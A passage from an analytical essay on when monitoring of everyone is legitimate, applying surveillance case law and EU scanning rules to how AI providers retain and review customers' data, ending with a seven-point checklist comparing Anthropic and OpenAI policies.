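Together the studies are decent evidence that publicity about surveillance deters some lawful reading, but poor evidence of how much. Neither measured AI users, for whom holding back can be harder. A person can easily skip a Wikipedia article, but the law firm has to give its agent the client's emails or do the sorting itself. An uneasy firm might therefore keep using the agent but leave out its most sensitive cases. The provider would see no fall in traffic, even though the clients with the most to hide,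 many of them for good reasons, would get slower and more expensive help.

Anthropic could use its 30-day rule to look for such an effect. It could check whether businesses that had zero data retention switched from older models to Fable less readily than other businesses did. Some of the difference would reflect legal duties rather than unease, so Anthropic would also need to ask customers why they didn't switch.

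Targeted monitoring can deter people too. Some of the plaintiffs in *Floyd* testified that stops made them feel unwelcome in parts of their own city. Scanning everyone may make a great many people slightly more careful, while selective monitoring may change the lives of the few groups it repeatedly targets. Studies of total traffic would mostly miss the second effect, because those groups can be a small part of the total.

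### Does it help if everyone shares the burden?

One of the best arguments for watching everyone is that the powerful then have to put up with it too. Scheindlin opened her opinion in *Floyd* by quoting Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote in a 1949 case about advertisements on delivery trucks that courts should "require that laws be equal in operation". Jackson reasoned that officials who can apply a rule to only a few people escape the political anger that would follow if they applied it to many. If a scan covers bankers, senators and the provider's own executives, some of them will notice when it goes too far and will have the influence to change it.

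There is some evidence that this works. The FBI improperly searched for members of Congress, among others, and in 2024 Congress tightened the rules for all searches for Americans. Large businesses objected to Anthropic's 30-day rule in the summer of 2026, and within three months both Anthropic and OpenAI had announced alternatives. By contrast, New York's stops fell mostly on people with little political influence, and they continued for years even though nearly nine in ten led to nothing. Scheindlin noted that the state's attorney general had warned the city about racially skewed stops in a report as early as 1999.

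But powerful people often use their influence to reduce only the monitoring they face themselves. The 2024 law requires the FBI to tell members of Congress when it searches for their names, except in active investigations. It does not require the same notice for the 19,000 campaign donors. Legislators have a good claim to some extra protection, because an executive agency that can secretly search for them can intimidate them. But the donors also have an interest in knowing when the FBI searches for their names.

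People outside the political community may get no protection. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* infers that even if Congress requires a warrant to search for Americans, agencies could still search for foreigners without one. An AI provider's foreign users could be in a similar position if the provider's home government decides which of them deserve protection.

The burden can also be unequal when everyone faces the same scan. Security researchers get more than their share of false flags, and closing an account does more harm to a small firm that depends on it than to a bank with three other suppliers. Scheindlin ended her opinion with a quotation that called stop and frisk "universal suspicion without individual evidence", but only a tenth of the stops were of white people, who were a third of the city's population.

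The argument for making everyone share the burden of monitoring is strongest when nobody can buy or negotiate an exemption and mistakes fall fairly evenly. Checking every traveller's luggage comes close to meeting these conditions. Current AI monitoring is further from meeting them, because a large customer can obtain terms under which the provider's staff never see its text, and a personal subscriber cannot. If the same terms applied to both, the large customer's lawyers would have a reason to argue for protections that also covered personal subscribers.

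## What rules could make monitoring of everyone legitimate?

Monitoring everyone is easiest to defend when people outside the organisation have approved its purpose, written rules limit what staff can do, and the rules apply to powerful customers as well as weak ones. American and European law both contain versions of these conditions, though Europe's courts also forbid some monitoring no matter how good the safeguards are. None of the Anthropic and OpenAI policies compared below meets all three conditions. The biggest gaps concern error rates, appeals and outside audits.

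### Baltimore's planes

On 1 May 2020 Baltimore began a six-month trial of a programme called Aerial Investigation Research. A private company flew planes over the city in daylight and took a photograph every second, each covering about 32 square miles. People appeared only as blurred dots. After a murder, shooting, armed robbery or carjacking, analysts could follow the dots near the scene backwards and forwards in time to identify the people. The programme kept its recordings for 45 days.

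In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled, eight to seven, that the programme was unconstitutional without a warrant. *Administrative Regulation of Programmatic Policing* (Slobogin, 2023) argues that this requirement was impossible to meet, because police can't get a warrant until there is a crime or a suspect, and the planes had to record before there was either. The same requirement, applied strictly, would also end camera networks and numberplate readers.

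Slobogin thinks the judges confused collecting data with using it. If police wanted to trace particular dots after a shooting, a court could reasonably require an order limited to the time and place of the crime. But a warrant hearing about one suspect is a poor way to decide whether to record a whole city, how long to keep the recordings, or which crimes justify opening them. An AI provider also has to make both kinds of decision. Anthropic's 30-day rule governs what the company keeps about everyone, and whether a reviewer may open the law firm's record is a separate decision.

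For programmes that deliberately affect large numbers of innocent people, Slobogin would replace the warrant with the procedure that other American agencies already follow. An elected body would have to authorise the programme and give the police a principle to work from. The police would then have to publish draft rules, take public comments, and be ready to justify the rules to a court. Officers would have to apply them evenly. Slobogin points out that agencies must follow this procedure to set the height of a fence around animals, so it is odd that police can skip it when they photograph a city.

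The governor, the mayor, the chamber of commerce and a group representing 100 churches endorsed Baltimore's programme. But the city council never debated it, and the public had no formal chance to comment on the rules. When the city tried the same kind of surveillance in 2016, hardly anyone outside the police leadership and the company knew about it. In Slobogin's view, this lack of democratic process should have been the reason for stopping the programme.

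Slobogin also helped write a set of policing principles that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, adopted in 2022. The principles treat a search as evenly applied if police search everyone in a group, a random or neutrally chosen part of it, or a part they have a sound basis for thinking more dangerous. The third option would let a provider watch agents with unrestricted internet access more closely than agents without it, as long as the provider wrote down the reason beforehand.

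### When elected bodies fail the people watched

Worf, in *The Case for Rational Basis Review of General Suspicionless Searches and Seizures*, argues that courts should usually defer when a legislature has authorised searches of a whole group, because groups can protect their interests through politics. The obvious objection is that legislatures often neglect the people a programme watches. Worf's argument is plausible for airline passengers, but much less so for the people New York's police kept stopping, who had little political influence, or for the foreigners in the Section 702 database, who cannot vote in the United States.

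Slobogin's own survey of American law supports the objection. The federal Privacy Act limits the personal information that agencies may keep, but largely exempts agencies whose main work is enforcing criminal law. New York City's surveillance system and most states' "fusion centers", where agencies pool information, lack explicit authorisation from a legislature. Slobogin argues that judges should refuse to allow a programme until a legislature has voted for it, but legislators can vote for a bad programme. Public comments and a court's review of the reasons for a programme would stop some bad ones, such as one that targets a neighbourhood without evidence. They would be less likely to stop an oppressive programme that is well reasoned and evenly applied.

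It can also be hard to tell who speaks for the people being watched. The local head of the Baltimore group Neighborhoods United wanted something done because murders were disrupting the city, "especially in the black population". Slobogin suggests that concern about the programme's racial impact may have helped to end it. A public debate in the council would have given both sides a hearing that neither the police department nor the appeals court was well placed to provide.

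A private provider has no elected body, such as a city council, to approve its monitoring. Anthropic designed its newer safeguards with more than 100 customers, but large businesses don't represent everyone who is monitored. A better substitute would be to publish draft monitoring rules and respond to comments from anyone whose words may be scanned, including personal subscribers and a law firm's clients. The company could still ignore the comments, since no court would review its reasons. For the most serious purposes, such as finding attempts to build biological weapons, a legislature could approve the purpose and set the limits without ordering any company to scan, since an order could turn the company's scan into a government search.

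### Scrapyards and hotel registers

The US Supreme Court has accepted written rules as a substitute for warrants most clearly in cases about business inspections. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), it allowed inspectors to enter mines without a warrant. The law required them to inspect every mine, fixed how often, and specified the standards owners had to meet, so inspectors had little choice about which mines to visit.

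*New York v. Burger* (1987) applied this idea to the police. New York required businesses that dismantled cars to hold a licence, keep a book listing their vehicles and parts, and allow inspections during business hours. Police officers who visited Joseph Burger's scrapyard in Brooklyn found he had no licence and no book. They checked the cars anyway and found stolen ones.

The Court upheld the search, reasoning that the trade was closely regulated, that the state had a substantial interest in reducing car theft, and that surprise inspections were necessary. It also held that the statute was an adequate substitute for a warrant, because it made owners aware that they would be inspected and limited the time, place and scope of inspections. Justice Brennan dissented, arguing that the statute let officers choose which yards to visit and how often, and that its real purpose was to find evidence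 of crime.

Brennan had the better argument, at least as a guide for AI monitoring. A rule can replace a warrant only if it takes decisions away from the person doing the search, and "may inspect during business hours" leaves most of them with the officer. The case also differs from that of an AI provider. Someone who opens a scrapyard knows that the state inspects scrapyards, and car parts reveal little private information, but the client who emailed the law firm has not entered a regulated trade.

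Hotels are a closer match, because they hold records about other people. Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, vehicle and payment method, keep the records for 90 days, and show them to any police officer who asked. An operator who refused could be jailed for up to six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four. Justice Sotomayor wrote for the majority that an operator must have a chance to get a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before being penalized for refusing it. Otherwise, officers could use repeated inspections to harass a hotel they disliked.

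Sotomayor thought the burden on police would be small. Most operators would hand over the register without objecting, and if an officer feared that an operator might alter it, the officer could secure it until someone had ruled. A provider can similarly freeze the flagged passage of an agent record, tell the law firm, and wait for a decision before anyone reads the passage.

*Patel*, however, gave the right to object to the hotel and did not require anyone to tell the guests that police wanted their names. A provider that notifies only the law firm likewise leaves out the firm's client, who may have more to lose.

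### Europe's two courts

In *Big Brother Watch* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that intelligence agencies may intercept communications in bulk, because they can't find every threat by starting from a known suspect. But it required "end-to-end safeguards". An independent body must approve the operation at the outset, when the agency defines its purpose and scope. The operation must then be supervised while it runs and independently reviewed afterwards.

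The British system failed in three ways. A government minister approved the warrants, the applications didn't say what categories of search term the agencies would use, and analysts could use terms linked to an identifiable person without prior approval. All three faults could occur at an AI provider. Searching stored traffic for a type of malware can affect many people a little, but an employee who searches it for the law firm's name is investigating the firm and should need someone else's approval first.

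Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque dissented in part and warned that the ruling had opened the way to an electronic Big Brother in Europe. The majority did largely stop asking whether bulk interception should exist at all and focused on how states run it.

In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that governments may not make phone and internet companies keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime, even serious crime. They may do so only against a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable, and only for a limited time and with independent review. To fight serious crime, they can order companies to keep data on particular groups or places, or to preserve existing data once there is a reason to.

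The court also allowed automated analysis of everyone's data during such a threat, but a person must re-examine each positive result before the authorities act against anyone. The ruling would be a serious obstacle to a government order that providers keep every prompt for 30 days to catch fraudsters, even if all access to the prompts were carefully logged. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which stores only flagged or sampled exchanges for the customers who use it, is closer to what the court accepts.

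The court relaxed its position in a second *La Quadrature du Net* case in 2024, about a French agency that pursued illegal downloading. It let companies keep everyone's internet addresses to help investigate even minor offences, as long as they stored the addresses strictly apart from other data so that nobody could combine them into a picture of a person's life. It also required independent approval later in the agency's procedure, when repeated matches could start to reveal someone's tastes or opinions. Similarly, a series of alerts about one law firm can reveal its client's problem even if a single alert does not.

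These rulings concern what governments may do or demand. Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act likewise bars governments from requiring general monitoring by companies that transmit or store other people's information, but it doesn't stop those companies from monitoring by choice. AI providers don't fit that definition neatly, because their models write their own answers instead of passing on someone else's. Article 8 therefore might not block a law ordering them to scan every conversation.

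### Permission to scan messages

In the United States, a scan that a company chooses to run is not a search under the Fourth Amendment. But the EU's privacy rules for electronic communications protect people's messages from the service that carries them as well as from the state, so a webmail or messaging company needs legal permission to scan for child abuse material.

That permission lapsed on 3 April 2026. Talks on extending it had reached an impasse on 16 March, as Agence Europe reported in *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). A new regulation dated 24 July restored the permission until 3 April 2028, according to CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*.

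For more than three months, companies lost their legal basis for scanning because elected politicians couldn't agree. This is good evidence that requiring authorisation can be a real limit, and that it can have serious drawbacks. In *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting*, the EPP Group, the largest centre-right group in the European Parliament, complained of an "unprecedented online blind spot". The EU's data protection supervisor, however, had criticised the proposed extension in February, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor calls for review of ePrivacy Directive derogation* (2026).

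The new regulation, European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), states that even voluntary scanning interferes with the rights of all users. It allows the scanning on conditions that would suit an AI monitor well:

- The company scans for the sole purpose of finding, reporting and removing child sexual abuse.
- It assesses the effect on privacy and consults the data protection authority before using a technology.
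- A person confirms newly detected images and suspected grooming before the company reports them.
- The company tells users about the scanning and gives them a way to complain.
- It publishes a report every year that includes the numbers and ratios of false positives.
- It deletes data on suspected abuse within 12 months of identifying it.

Another condition would be much harder for an AI provider to meet. Software that scans text must be able only to detect patterns that point to possible abuse, not to deduce the substance of a message. A language model that can summarise a client's letter doesn't seem to qualify, whatever it is told to look for. The regulation covers messages between people, so it probably doesn't apply to a lawyer's instructions to an agent. It also excludes end-to-end encrypted messages. France called that exclusion very broad when it voted for the text, according to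 the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026).

Parliament and the member states are still negotiating the permanent rules, and they disagree about whether services may choose to scan all their users or must scan only suspects, according to Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*. Parliament insists on targeted monitoring with a judge's permission, according to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that at least nine countries want to let companies look for known images, new images and grooming, while some want to let them look only for known images.

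Negotiators have also discussed combining voluntary scanning with broader compulsory orders, as Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. Critics object that this would add measures to mass surveillance, not strike a compromise between mass surveillance and targeted measures. A proposal leaked on 1 December would drop the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the voluntary scheme. As of early December, negotiators hoped to finish on 8 December, but a deal was far from certain. If they failed, the interim rules would continue until 2028.

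The German Bar Association argues that making suspicionless mass surveillance voluntary for companies doesn't make it compatible with the rule of law. That is right from the user's side, since users are scanned whether or not the company had a choice. The association wants to require a concrete suspicion and a judge's order in every case, and to protect lawyers' communications. Those requirements may go too far for exact copies of known images, where matches are rarely wrong and the software doesn't have to interpret anything. They are more persuasive for new images and grooming, where software has to interpret the content, as AI providers' classifiers do.

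### Logs that the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in hiring or policing, to record events automatically so that people can trace what went wrong. Suppliers must monitor how these systems perform after sale, and companies that supply or use them must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months, because a missing log can hide a fault. The scanning regulation instead sets a maximum storage period to protect the people whose messages are stored. Records of an AI agent's activity raise both concerns, since they can contain a user's messages as well as the evidence needed to trace a fault.

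Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties probably wouldn't apply to the law firm's agent anyway, because the Act's entry on the justice system covers tools for courts, not a private firm's email sorting.

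A provider can meet both aims by storing different parts of the record for different periods. It could keep the list of commands, times and destinations for six months, and delete the emails after 30 days unless a reviewer has found a reason to keep a passage.

### A checklist for an AI monitor

Seven requirements follow from these laws and principles. The table applies them to Anthropic's 30-day rule, OpenAI's default logs, and OpenAI's Safety Retention, which lets staff read flagged content from certain customers. "Silent" means that the company's published description of the arrangement doesn't address the requirement.

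| Requirement | Anthropic: 30-day rule | OpenAI: default logs | OpenAI: Safety Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Meets: finding patterns of misuse | Partly: enforcing all policies and agreements | Partly: severe risk, but staff can read about lesser breaches |
| Published categories and error rates | Partly: examples of misuse, no error rates | Partly: refers to usage policies, no error rates | Partly: refers to usage policies, no error rates |
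| Separation from other uses | Silent on which uses it excludes | Partly: no training unless the customer opts in | Partly: no training unless the customer opts in |
| Recorded trigger for human reading | Partly: logs every access, but a flag is only an example | Silent | Partly: requires a flag, silent on records |
| Notice and appeal | Partly: general notice, silent on appeal | Partly: general notice, silent on appeal | Partly: written notice in advance, silent on appeal |
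| Deletion date | Partly: 30 days, but none given for flagged data | Partly: usually 30 days, but OpenAI can extend it | Silent on flagged content |
| Outside audit | Silent | Silent | Silent |

OpenAI can apply Safety Retention to a customer only for a severe risk, but its staff may then read anything that classifiers detect as a potential breach of its usage policies or the customer's agreement. If OpenAI suspected the law firm of a cyberattack, a reviewer could read a passage flagged for some minor breach. OpenAI could fix this by letting staff read only passages flagged for the risk that justified the measure.

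Error rates are the easiest gap to fill. Anthropic has published how often its weapons scanner flags traffic, but customers can't work out from that rate how many flags were wrong. The EU regulation already requires false-positive figures from messaging companies, so AI providers could report them too, for each category and for groups such as security researchers. Disclosing that reviewers rejected 85% of last quarter's flags would help attackers very little, though providers may worry about it. Attackers would gain more from knowing the exact threshold or which phrases set off an alert.

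OpenAI's promise not to train on customers' data rules out only one other use. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's description would clearly stop an executive from searching safety logs for evidence to use in a lawsuit against the company. The watertight separation in the French downloading case is a better model. Under it, only the safety software could query the stored text without outside approval. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards come closer to this because the customer can hold the stored text under its own encryption keys.

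Anthropic is well ahead on recording who reads what. Its reviewers cannot suppress or change the access log. The American Law Institute's principles also call for an unalterable log, but they require it to show the purpose of each access. Anthropic's description doesn't mention recording the reason or requiring reviewers to write it before they open the file. Adding this would be a small change, since Anthropic already logs every access.

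Providers have developed notice further than appeal. OpenAI warns a business in writing before applying Safety Retention, and Anthropic offers eligible organisations "access transparency" logs, which should help them see when someone opens their data. Neither company describes a way for customers to object before a neutral person, which *Patel* required for hotels. The number of appeals could be manageable. At the hypothetical provider with 10 million sessions a day, about 586 flagged sessions reach human reviewers daily. If the provider preserved each flagged passage but delayed review to allow objections, and one user in ten objected, someone would have to decide about 59 disputes a day. When someone's life was in danger, the provider could review the passage immediately and hear the objection afterwards.

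The most sensitive data has the weakest deletion deadlines. In its description of the rule, Anthropic gives no date for deleting flagged traffic, and OpenAI gives none for default logs it keeps beyond the usual 30 days. Keeping such data longer makes sense during an investigation, but most flags are wrong, so without a final date a provider could keep an innocent firm's breach files longer than everyone else's correspondence. The EU's 12-month limit is a reasonable maximum, and a provider should delete a passage as soon as a reviewer clears it.

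An outside audit is the only item that none of the three arrangements includes, and the other six depend on it. METR's work at both companies covered the risks from their own agents, not how staff handle customers' records. An auditor could check access to those records without reading much confidential text, by comparing the access log with the written triggers. If 1% of record openings had no valid trigger, an auditor who checked 300 openings at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one such case (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). But this test could have missed the FBI's unlogged filter every year, so the auditor would also have to look for ways to open a record without leaving a log entry.
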